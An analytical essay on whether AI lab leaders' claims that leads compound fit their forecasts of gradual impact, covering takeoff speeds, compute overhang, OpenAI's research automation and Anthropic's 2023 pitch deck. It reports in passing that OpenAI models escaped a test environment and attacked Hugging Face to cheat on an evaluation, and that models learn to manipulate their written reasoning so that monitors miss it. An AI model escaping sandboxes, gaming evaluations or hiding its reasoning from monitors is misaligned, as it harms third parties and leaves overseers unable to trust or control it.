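# Whether AI lab leaders' claims about runaway leads conflict with their forecasts of gradual impact

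## What a compounding lead is, and when it conflicts with gradual change

In a 2025 interview with WIRED, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, acknowledged that a small lead in AI might become a very large one, but said he expected an incremental shift. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude, have also expressed versions of both ideas. All three run frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the best current level. The labs are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though each lab defines it differently and Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". Whether the two ideas conflict depends on what is getting ahead of what and how slow "gradual" is, and the usual terms leave both unclear.

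### How AI could speed up its own development

The case for a runaway lead starts from recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs and builds a more capable successor. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design even better machines. He called the result an intelligence explosion.

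Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, to include cases where humans still do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. So a lab leader can say that self-improvement has begun without predicting an explosion. According to Axios in *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis described the current stage in May 2026 as "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents make engineers much more productive.

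*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in two steps. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The group, which includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, estimates that once AI does research at expert level for about today's running costs, the computing power ("compute") of one frontier developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands frontier companies now employ. Better software can be used in the loop almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years because it requires factories and construction.

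Several things work against compounding. Ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks resist automation, and some steps take a long time however clever the researcher is. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, though they think newer systems are likely approaching that level. Hassabis has been more reserved. In a discussion the World Economic Forum recorded at Davos in January 2026, he said it remained to be seen whether the loop could close without a human in it.

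### Two ways to measure a lead

A time lead is the number of months a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A capability lead is how much more capable the leader's AI is than the follower's at a given moment. People use "ahead" for both, which causes little confusion while the pace of progress is steady.

Suppose two labs travel the same path, the follower L months behind, and capability doubles every d months. The leader's AI is then 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead makes the leader's AI twice as capable. If doubling speeds up to once a month, the same lead makes it 16 times as capable, even though the follower has made no mistake and is still only four months behind. Ord has this effect in mind when he warns that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months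 behind, and so make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

A compounding lead is one that grows because being ahead makes the leader improve faster. Suppose the leader starts at level 2 and the follower at level 1, and a lab's AI begins to double its own capability every month once the lab reaches level 2. The leader takes off immediately. The follower, still improving at the old pace, reaches level 2 four months later, when the leader is at 32, or 16 times as high. This gap seems to be an example of a compounding lead, though it doesn't show whether the follower can ever catch up. What happens next depends on whether the follower can take off as well.

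| Month | Leader | Follower that also speeds up | Follower that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 512 | 32 | 4 |

At month four, the capability lead is 16 in both cases. A follower that speeds up is still exactly four months behind at both month four and month eight. A follower stuck at the old pace is 16 months behind at month four and 28 at month eight.

So fast self-improvement alone doesn't show that nobody can catch the leader. There must also be a reason why the follower won't get the same acceleration later. Perhaps the leader has bought up the chips or kept a crucial method secret. Alternatively, the leader might use a few months of overwhelming superiority to end the competition. Chan and colleagues worry about something similar between states, where an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. They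 also say that the spread of capabilities to other actors could help preserve checks on power.

The example also assumes, generously, that capability can be measured in units. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the field has no agreed measure even of how far AI has automated AI research. One possible measure of capability is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit evaluator. It is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. On that measure, a 16-fold lead might mean that the leader's time horizon is 32 hours and the follower's is two. Tadepalli defines capability as the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. On his definition, a leader at 100 per cent is ahead of a follower at 50 per cent by a factor of only 2. Any further gains would have to show up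 as what he calls efficiency, the research output from each unit of compute on automated tasks.

### Why a "slow" takeoff is still fast

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* explains that the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured its speed by how long this transition takes. According to the research group AI Impacts, he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

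Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a different test, and much of the later debate uses his sense of "slow". In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, which is closer to the world economy's usual rate, doubling takes more than two decades. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic acceleration on record, and most of it would count as "moderate" in Bostrom's terms.

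In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued for a slow takeoff on the grounds that someone will work out how to build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds the real thing, and that the slightly worse version would already transform the world. He contrasted this with a picture in which AGI arrives as a breakthrough within a small group. In this debate, then, "fast" often implies that one group pulls away, and "slow" that many actors move together. But the length of a transition doesn't determine whether one group leads it. A single lab could stay ahead throughout a ten-year transition, and five labs could stay level through a one-year transition.

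People also use "slow" to mean smooth. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may take less calendar time than an abrupt one, and *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives the face of Mount Everest as an example of something gradual and continuous that nobody would want to ski down. This distinction matters for reading Hassabis. At Stanford, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June, he said AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. The Industrial Revolution took about a century, so he is describing a change that takes about a decade. That change could be incremental in the sense of happening year by year, but it would hardly be gentle.

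In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for the funder Open Philanthropy, separates capabilities takeoff (how quickly AI improves) from impact takeoff (how quickly its effects on some part of the world grow). He guessed that it would take about three years to go from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the economy's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. He guessed that it would take about ten years to go from actually deploying AI in 20 per cent of economic tasks to deploying it in more than 95 per cent, assuming that people keep the AI aligned with their aims. Deployment would take longer because new technologies usually take decades to show up in growth figures, threatened workers and organisations resist, and people will be cautious about handing over decisions.

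Davidson made one exception, for AI research. He expected regulation to constrain it less and labs to want to use their own systems immediately, so impact inside the lab would track capability closely. A lab could then make explosive progress while hospitals and government offices changed at an ordinary pace. Davidson held this view weakly and said it might be wrong because a lab may keep its best systems for its own research, then deploy superhuman AI all at once when the research gains run out. The rest of the world would then see very little impact until that deployment, when the impact would be large and sudden.

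### Four questions for each pair of statements

A gradual-impact claim is a forecast that AI's effects on science, the economy or society will spread over years, whatever happens inside the labs. Four questions help determine whether such a forecast contradicts a claim about runaway leads.

1. Do they concern the same thing? A lab's position against its rivals is a different subject from the world's rate of change. Chan and colleagues warn about modest leads becoming decisive, and a few sentences later say that even superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Both can be true.
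2. Do they concern the same period? Someone may expect steady progress up to AGI and something much less steady after it. "The next few years" in an interview from 2023 has also mostly gone by.
3. Are they the same kind of statement? Leaders forecast, raise possibilities, warn, and say what they would prefer, often in a single answer. Asked in 2025 about a system that improves itself, Hassabis said that it was potentially possible, that he wasn't sure it was desirable because it would be "a kind of hard takeoff scenario" (a fast one), and that current gains were more incremental, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. None of those three remarks contradicts another.
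4. Do they concern the same competitors? "Nobody can catch up" might refer to start-ups without billions of dollars, to the other two or three leading companies, or to China. A lab can be out of reach of every newcomer and level with its oldest rival.

Two claims contradict each other only if the answer to all four questions is yes. Even then, they may not, because "this might happen" is consistent with "this might not", and a 20 per cent chance of a runaway lead is consistent with an 80 per cent chance of a close race. Claims that don't contradict each other can still need explaining. Someone who says he would prefer a slow transition, but works on building the thing most likely to make it fast, has not logically contradicted himself, though it is fair to ask him how the preference shapes his work.

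A hypothetical chief executive tells investors that by the end of 2028 her company will be further ahead of every other AI company than it has ever been. A month later, she tells a legislature that at the end of 2028 half a dozen AI companies, including hers, will be offering models of nearly equal ability. Both forecasts concern the relative position of the same companies at the same date, so they can't both be right unless her company has never had more than a tiny lead.

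Now suppose she tells the investors that by the end of 2028 no other company will be able to catch hers, and tells the legislature that AI will need until the 2040s to change how most hospitals work. Both forecasts could be true, although she is again giving one audience a thrilling story and the other a calming one. The first is about her company's lead over competitors, while the second is about hospitals and covers a different period. Her company could have a model sixteen times as capable as anyone else's and still wait years for the results of a clinical trial.

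Her reasons might still conflict. If she expects hospitals to change slowly because experiments take time whoever designs them, she has to explain why AI research, which also depends on experiments, would not be slowed in the same way. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If every turn of the loop needed a new run that long, a leader four months ahead could complete little more than one turn before the follower reached the leader's starting point. Labs can shorten the turn by improving an existing model after its main training, though nobody has good evidence on how much this helps. Part of her answer could be that AI agents can test a change to AI software and see the result quickly, while biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback.

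## OpenAI's preference for a slow takeoff and its drive to automate research

In February 2023, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman's essay on how the company meant to approach AGI. He wanted a slow takeoff but didn't predict one. He argued that a gradual transition would be better than a sudden one because governments and ordinary people would have time to see what was happening, experience the benefits and harms for themselves and put rules in place. He also thought a slower takeoff would be "easier to make safe". But he wrote that an AGI that could speed up its own development might bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and he expected the transition "to happen pretty quickly in the final stages" even if it started slowly.

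Altman also warned that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far beyond human ability whose aims differ from ours, could do the world grievous harm, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead" could too. He didn't explain how the regime would get its lead or whether the lead would grow. A fast final stage alone might produce a decisive lead, since it would turn a lead of a few months into a large lead in capability.

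Most of the essay's remedies assume several serious contenders. Altman thought the leading projects would probably have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and that the most advanced might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. He also pointed to OpenAI's Charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first. A company sure that its own lead would compound would hardly expect to act on that commitment.

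### Why AGI sooner might mean a slower takeoff

OpenAI says a slower takeoff is safer, but it is still hurrying to develop AI. Altman explains this by distinguishing how soon AGI arrives from how fast AI improves afterwards. AGI could arrive sooner or later, and the takeoff that follows could be slow or fast. Of these four combinations, he wrote that "many of us" thought the safest was AGI soon, followed by a slow takeoff. His argument uses the idea of a compute overhang, which is computing power already built that could be used at once to exploit a new advance.

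1. The sooner AGI arrives, the smaller the compute overhang will be.
2. With a smaller overhang, whoever builds the first AGI must wait for new chips and data centres before scaling it up much further, so takeoff is slower.
3. A slower takeoff gives researchers more time to learn by experiment how to make powerful AI safe, and gives everyone else more time to adapt.
4. Developers will also find it easier to coordinate if AGI comes soon.

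Suppose building an AGI takes 100,000 chips. If researchers discover the method when the largest developer owns 200,000, the developer can immediately double the compute behind the system. If they discover it four years later and the developer's stock of chips has doubled every year, the developer owns 3.2 million chips and can immediately increase the compute 32-fold. In both cases, further increases have to wait for construction.

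The point about coordination doesn't depend on the overhang. In a footnote, Altman listed AGI's apparent need for huge amounts of compute as one of several unexpected gifts, because it meant the world would know who was working on AGI. A handful of large Western labs would presumably also find it easier to agree on a slowdown than a larger, more scattered group would.

The argument also requires that time after the first AGI be worth much more than time before it. If hurrying brings AGI forward by four years and stretches the takeoff from one year to two, the world loses four years of preparation and gains one year of working with very powerful systems. That could be worthwhile if safety researchers learn much more from such systems than from today's, but the essay includes no estimate of the value of either period.

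### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander focused on the downside of the trade in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat, and keeps pumping oil in the meantime. Forecasters on Metaculus had recently moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected they had overreacted, but by their forecasts, researchers working on how to control AI had lost twelve of their twenty years.

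Alexander also thought the case for gradual change did not support what OpenAI was doing. A developer who wanted to give society time to adapt would release one system, wait until people had adjusted to it and researchers had learned what they could, and then release the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot for its search engine Bing in February and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He considered OpenAI gradualist only in that it wasn't doing a lot of research in secret and then releasing everything at once.

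Alexander then tried to make a better case for OpenAI, though he admitted he hadn't asked the company. In his version of the compute argument, people could probably cope with an AI with an IQ of 200 but perhaps not one with an IQ of 1,000, so they should want the transition between the two to be slow. If researchers have already found the most efficient algorithms by then, the only way to improve the AI is to buy bigger computers, which takes time and attracts attention. But if they have missed easy improvements, the weaker AI could find them and improve quickly on the computers it already has. This strengthens Altman's argument because undiscovered software improvements, as well as a reserve of chips, could speed up the transition.

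He also reconstructed a race argument, which holds that if careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones, they should keep that lead until AI becomes dangerous. They should then use the two years to work on safety, when studying it would be most useful. A third argument was that going faster now might lengthen the warning time between the first really frightening AI incident and a catastrophe.

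Alexander doubted all three. In Astral Codex Ten, he went through the history of leads in AI and found that they had not lasted. DeepMind thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. A few months after OpenAI released its GPT language models, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. A few months after it released the image generator DALL-E, little-known start-ups had their own. This is good evidence against the plan to save up a lead. It is also some evidence against compounding leads, though only for a period when AI did very little of the labs' research.

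It does not weaken the compute argument, however, since an overhang could make takeoff fast even if all labs were equally advanced. Alexander's main doubt about that argument was whether later time was worth so much more than earlier time. The safety researchers he had spoken to said they already had plenty of work to do on existing models. He also doubted that companies would behave well at the end, when a lead would be easiest to turn into lucrative products.

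### What happens if OpenAI builds the chips itself

OpenAI's own building programme is a more direct problem for the first step. If the developer whose stock of chips doubles every year started doubling it every six months, it would own 3.2 million chips after two years instead of four. AGI could then arrive two years sooner and the developer would still have the same 32-fold reserve. The amount of compute that exists when researchers discover the method matters more than the date, which is only a rough guide to that amount.

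Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank were building an 800-acre data-centre complex in Abilene, Texas, the flagship of their Stargate project. Altman said the site was "just a small fraction of what we're building". In August 2026 he described compute as probably the most expensive infrastructure project in history, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*.

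Altman has also said that AGI is achievable on current hardware. Windows Central's *Sam Altman believes AGI is "achievable with current hardware"* reports the remark alongside a $7 trillion plan for 36 semiconductor plants and more data centres. If he meant that the machines that existed then would be enough, every data centre added since has enlarged the overhang. But he may have meant only that AGI needs no new kind of chip, which would tell us little about how much hardware it needs.

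The best reply is that none of these chips is idle. Altman said at Abilene that everything OpenAI was building still wouldn't be enough even to meet the demand for ChatGPT. Pachocki (2026) also argues in *An Alien Mind* that AI becomes more intelligent over several years as developers scale it to larger computers, and that progress in algorithms tends to go with access to compute. If so, developers will build AGI at roughly the time they first have enough compute for it, with little in reserve. The dangerous course would be to stop the research while chip factories kept running, because unused compute would then accumulate.

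This is a reasonable answer about training the first AGI, but a weaker one about what happens afterward. Once training ends, the same machines can run copies of the result. The millions of AI researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would amount to a very large overhang. This is true even if the machines were busy until that day, because an overhang only requires that their owner can switch them to something more valuable.

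OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how quickly an owner of computing power can redirect it. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its new model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning, a kind of training, fell by 59.2 per cent for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2 per cent for all others. The increase offset about 85 per cent of the loss, so on those figures the total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI concluded that compute "remains valuable and flexible" when new controls arrive, and will be put to other uses. Presumably it could be redirected just as easily to an AI that had become very good at research.

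Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, are a small-scale test of the premise. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said that reasoning had an "overhang of compute, data, and algorithmic efficiency improvements", according to Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. So there was a reserve for a new method to draw on, even though the leading labs had been moving as fast as they could. But using it still took time. McGrew gave the example of the step from the model o1-preview to its successor o3, where adding tool use was an obvious improvement but took months.

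The compute argument therefore supports only part of OpenAI's position. It is a decent reason not to halt research while the world keeps stockpiling chips. But it doesn't show that building chips faster makes takeoff slower, and it is no reason to reject slowing both research and chip building. Slowing both would be close to the limit on compute growth that Altman suggested in the same essay.

### Altman's later statements about speed

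In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in January 2025, Altman said that a fast takeoff was "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago", according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*.

Five months later, Altman published *The Gentle Singularity*, a title that sounds like a return to the gradual view. He announced that "the takeoff has started" and wrote that perhaps nothing about advanced AI was as significant as its use in speeding up AI research. If researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, he argued, the rate of progress would obviously be quite different. He described people's existing use of AI to help create better AI as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", distinct from a system that rewrites its own code with no human involved.

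Altman also described other feedback loops. Revenue from AI pays for more data centres, which run more powerful AI. Robots might eventually mine the materials, drive the trucks and run the factories needed to build more robots, chip plants and data centres. This is in tension with the 2023 argument that slow construction would hold back takeoff after the first AGI. If data centres can in some sense build other data centres, as he suggested they might before long, construction would itself speed up.

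Altman called the singularity gentle partly because he expected some things to stay the same, such as people loving their families and swimming in lakes in the 2030s. But he was mostly describing how change feels. People are amazed by each new ability, get used to it and start wondering about the next, so "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". He called the process one smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Any exponential curve looks that way, however fast it doubles. In the same essay he imagined the world going from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning to colonise space the next. When he forecast that people will live "in much the same way", he meant that many will choose to.

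In February 2026, Altman said in New Delhi that AGI felt "pretty close at this point" and that he found the pace "stressful and anxiety-inducing", according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026). In the same conversation he predicted "a faster takeoff than I originally thought". By July he was saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity".

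That last claim is difficult to test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that if the singularity begins while daily life still seems normal, people could treat each new AI capability as another sign of it. A week earlier, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that even this fell short of the singularity, because the models were pursuing a task that people had set them and OpenAI could still shut them down.

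Altman sounded different in August, when he talked to the podcaster David Senra. Calcalist quotes him as saying he had expected "much more disruption" very quickly after GPT-4 in 2023, with software businesses "up for grabs right away". He said this hadn't happened because people keep doing what they already do and buying from the same companies. He was grateful for this inertia, which he thought would make the transition "smoother and slower", but he said it also meant that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". The Next Web pointed out that he did not say which of OpenAI's forecasts he now thought were wrong.

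Within six months, Altman said both that takeoff would be faster than he had thought and that the transition would be slower. These remarks are compatible because, in Davidson's terms, the first is about capabilities takeoff and the second is about impact takeoff. If Altman is right about both, the gap between the AI inside the labs and the AI in ordinary use will grow more than he used to expect.

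The two speeds affect each other because customers help pay for the compute. Calcalist, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's revenue rose 17.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss rose 32.3 per cent, to $12.3 billion. A company losing that much needs outside money as well as revenue to keep building. If slow adoption by businesses worried investors, it would eventually slow the lab too.

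### How much of OpenAI's research AI does

In October 2025 Altman set two targets for automating OpenAI's own work: an AI with the skills of a research intern by September 2026, and a more capable automated researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its measurements, it had met the first and was "making strong progress" towards the second. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

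The figures show that use rose very rapidly. At the start of the year, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation, ranked by usage, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median member was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and someone at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Before June, the agents together ran for fewer hours than the human staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

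Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output for each human day, a stronger claim than OpenAI made. OpenAI counted the time agents spent running, so three agents that spend eight hours on a dead end add three workdays to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* more carefully describes the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

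Success rates are better evidence of automation, and they are less dramatic. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had done what researchers asked, excluding uncertain outcomes. Success generally increased from January to July at several levels of difficulty. But over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure counts a single small correction the same as repeated rescue, so it doesn't measure how much help the agents needed. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and people still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

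The speed of research itself is still uncertain. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown significantly since 2025, which could account for part of the rise. It expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. Suppose agents take over 80 per cent of the work in a project and do that part ten times as fast. The project then needs 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't make it more than five times as fast unless they also took over some of the remaining 20 per cent.

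The figures are evidence that the loop of AI improving AI has started at OpenAI, but they don't compare OpenAI with other labs. If the other labs' agents are improving at the same rate, OpenAI may not have gained on them.

### Pachocki's case for caution

On the day OpenAI published these measurements, its chief scientist argued that the industry was not ready for what they implied. Pachocki wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and that the next few years would probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones. He called for "extreme caution". OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. One of his worries was that this method is becoming less reliable as models learn to manipulate their reasoning and to do more without writing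 anything down.

He concluded that no lab had solved these problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which he wanted to become mandatory. OpenAI had just tried a limited slowdown after the Hugging Face attack, pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while some other research continued.

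Yet Pachocki also said that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believed this was "the only way to remain at the frontier". He added that he didn't think researchers should collectively accelerate the field greatly. His strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other AI.

Kahn calls this circular, since the remedy for powerful AI is more powerful AI. That seems a little unfair, because Pachocki's reason depends on what others do. If rivals and criminals will have dangerous systems anyway, a defender has reason to build better ones, and if everybody slowed down, much of that need would go away. This is an ordinary collective-action problem, in which each lab has a reason to do what all of them would be better off not doing. The case for hurrying therefore weakens as his call for slowdowns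 succeeds.

OpenAI's case for automated research also differs from the case for hurrying that Altman made in 2023, when he argued that moving sooner would slow takeoff by keeping the overhang small. OpenAI still prefers a manageable pace, but it no longer argues that hurrying would produce one, and neither of its September 2026 posts mentions an overhang. It now justifies automated research by its benefits to people and the help it could give with alignment and defence, while warning that rapid self-improvement isn't necessarily an outcome OpenAI should pursue.

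### Whose lead would compound?

Neither Altman nor Pachocki predicts in these statements from 2023 to 2026 that OpenAI's own lead would compound. The 2023 warning was about an autocratic regime having the lead. In 2025 Altman said "the whole industry, not just OpenAI" was building "a brain for the world", and he wanted superintelligence to be widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He told Senra that one of his two main worries about AI was power becoming too centralised in one company, model or person. Pachocki feared an extreme concentration of power once a few people with a large computer could do what used to take thousands of experts. Both men warn about what somebody might gain, without saying whether that could be OpenAI.

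Pachocki's remark about the frontier comes closest to a claim about OpenAI's position. If automating research is the only way to stay at the front, labs that do it will pull away from labs that don't. But the remark doesn't imply that the first lab to automate would leave the second one to do so behind.

The statements here do not contradict each other when compared using the four questions about subject, period, kind of statement and competitors. In 2023 Altman said he preferred a slow takeoff, but he forecast that its final stage would be quick. In 2025 he wrote about early self-improvement in the context of research, and his remark about people swimming in lakes concerned daily life. Pachocki called for all the labs to slow down together, while his account of OpenAI's strategy described what one lab does when the others carry on.

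OpenAI's preference for a slow takeoff is harder to reconcile with its research programme. Its leaders think a slower takeoff is safer, but they have set a date for automating research, the development most likely to make takeoff fast. Pachocki answers that OpenAI would otherwise lose its place at the frontier. It would presumably also lose the influence over AGI that he says it sought scale to get. This argument depends on the other leading labs automating their research as well. If they do so at about the same time, each lab could spend heavily on the race and make takeoff faster for everybody, yet remain as many months ahead or behind as before.

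## Anthropic's 2023 prediction that the leaders could not be caught

Anthropic made a dated prediction that the leading AI companies could not be caught, which is missing from Altman's and Pachocki's statements. In the spring of 2023, TechCrunch obtained Anthropic's pitch deck, a set of slides for potential investors. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) relays the main passages. Anthropic thought that the models it was planning could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

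Anthropic was still a small company and had released its first chatbot, Claude, only a month earlier. It had already raised $704 million and was seeking another $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. It wanted to raise $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI and enter a dozen major industries. Much of the deck described Claude-Next, a planned model that Anthropic expected to be ten times as powerful as existing AI and to take 18 months and a billion dollars to build. Training it would require about 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual calculations. At the peak speed AIwire gave for the world's fastest supercomputer, 1.1 × 10^18 operations a second, that would take about 105 days.

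### Why the leaders would stay ahead

Anthropic gives no reason for its prediction in the passages that AIwire quotes. It may have been thinking of AI that speeds up AI research, but the evidence for this is weak. Anthropic described Claude-Next as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", which AIwire connects with constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and correct its own answers according to written principles. That method reduces the need for human feedback in training, but it doesn't enable a model to do the research needed to design its successor.

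Revenue is a more natural explanation, because the remark about automating the economy comes immediately before the prediction. If each generation of models cost five times as much as the last, a $1 billion model would be followed by a $5 billion one. A company that earned $10 billion from the first could pay for the second out of that revenue, while a company that earned $200 million would need investors willing to bet on a product that was behind its competitor's. The leader's advantage would then grow with each generation, as long as customers strongly preferred the best model to the second best.

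Rising costs could also keep newcomers out, and this explanation best fits the rest of the deck, since Anthropic was explaining why it needed so much money. If a competitive model keeps getting more expensive, a newcomer eventually can't raise enough to build one. But this wouldn't be a compounding lead, because the leaders would only need to have paid while the price was still within reach. The argument also suits a start-up that is raising money, because it gives investors a reason to pay now.

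A follower can now train a model with as much computation as Anthropic planned to use in 2023, but the leaders may be using many times more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. That is twice the figure for Claude-Next, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few weeks before the deck became public. By April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek was using about 10^25 operations for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 5 × 10^26, though it marks that estimate as speculative.

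Revenue has bought Anthropic a great deal of compute. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026) reports that it raised $65 billion in May 2026, thirteen times what it had hoped to raise over two years, and that its annualised revenue had reached $47 billion. In 2025 it spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But the funding announcement also put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in reported revenue. OpenAI had the most famous product in the industry and the best model for most of 2023, when Anthropic had barely started selling anything. If revenue does lock in a leader, it had not begun to do so by then.

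### Who counts as "anyone"

Critics and defenders of Anthropic have argued about whether the prediction covers OpenAI. Taken literally, "anyone" includes OpenAI. A company raising billions of dollars to compete with OpenAI would want investors to think it could finish ahead, and most of them would probably have read the sentence that way.

The subject of the sentence is plural, though. If several companies train the best models, they can't all be too far ahead of one another to catch, so "anyone" would have to mean anyone outside the group. The plural makes that reading defensible, but Anthropic might only have been speaking generally, as people do when they say that companies that get to a market first tend to win it.

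That narrower reading describes an oligopoly, a market that a few sellers control. Two or three companies have the best models. If a challenger spends $10 billion to match them, they cut their prices or release something better that they had been holding back. The challenger now has the fourth-best product and no way to recover its money. Investors become reluctant to fund another attempt, and the leaders stay ahead because no one thinks it is worth trying to catch them.

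Defenders of this reading are usually thinking of start-ups. But the prediction would also apply to an established company that had dropped out of the leading group by 2026, so it is a stronger claim than "new entrants will struggle".

The argument matters to people partly because Anthropic had a reputation for not wanting to push the frontier of available AI beyond what its rivals had already reached. Its early conduct fits that reputation. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that by the summer of 2022 the company had finished training a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen, and that he worried about what would happen if he released it. Claude reached the public the following March, after ChatGPT. But the evidence for a commitment seems to be mostly private conversations and word of mouth, so it is hard to establish exactly what anyone promised.

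Some critics think Anthropic must have misled either the investors who heard about an uncatchable lead or the supporters who heard that it wouldn't seek one. Defenders reply that Anthropic could train a better model than OpenAI's without releasing it, or could stay level with OpenAI while both moved out of everyone else's reach. Even the plan for a model ten times as powerful as existing ones doesn't settle whether Anthropic meant to pull ahead, because other labs would also have had 18 months to improve.

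These replies avoid a logical contradiction, because Anthropic forecast what would happen to whichever companies led in 2025 and 2026, and a forecast can't contradict an intention. They are less convincing as an account of what Anthropic meant to convey. It is hard to imagine a company asking for $5 billion on the understanding that it will never sell a better product than its main competitor.

### How long leads have lasted

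If "anyone" does include the other leading labs, the record so far counts against the prediction. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

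Epoch counts changes in the leading model, and a company often replaces its own. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which makes the race sound closer than it was. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024, and o1, also from OpenAI, replaced it 96 days later, so the company led for 194 days without interruption. By the scores Epoch lists, OpenAI also led from June 2025 to June 2026, except for 23 days after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

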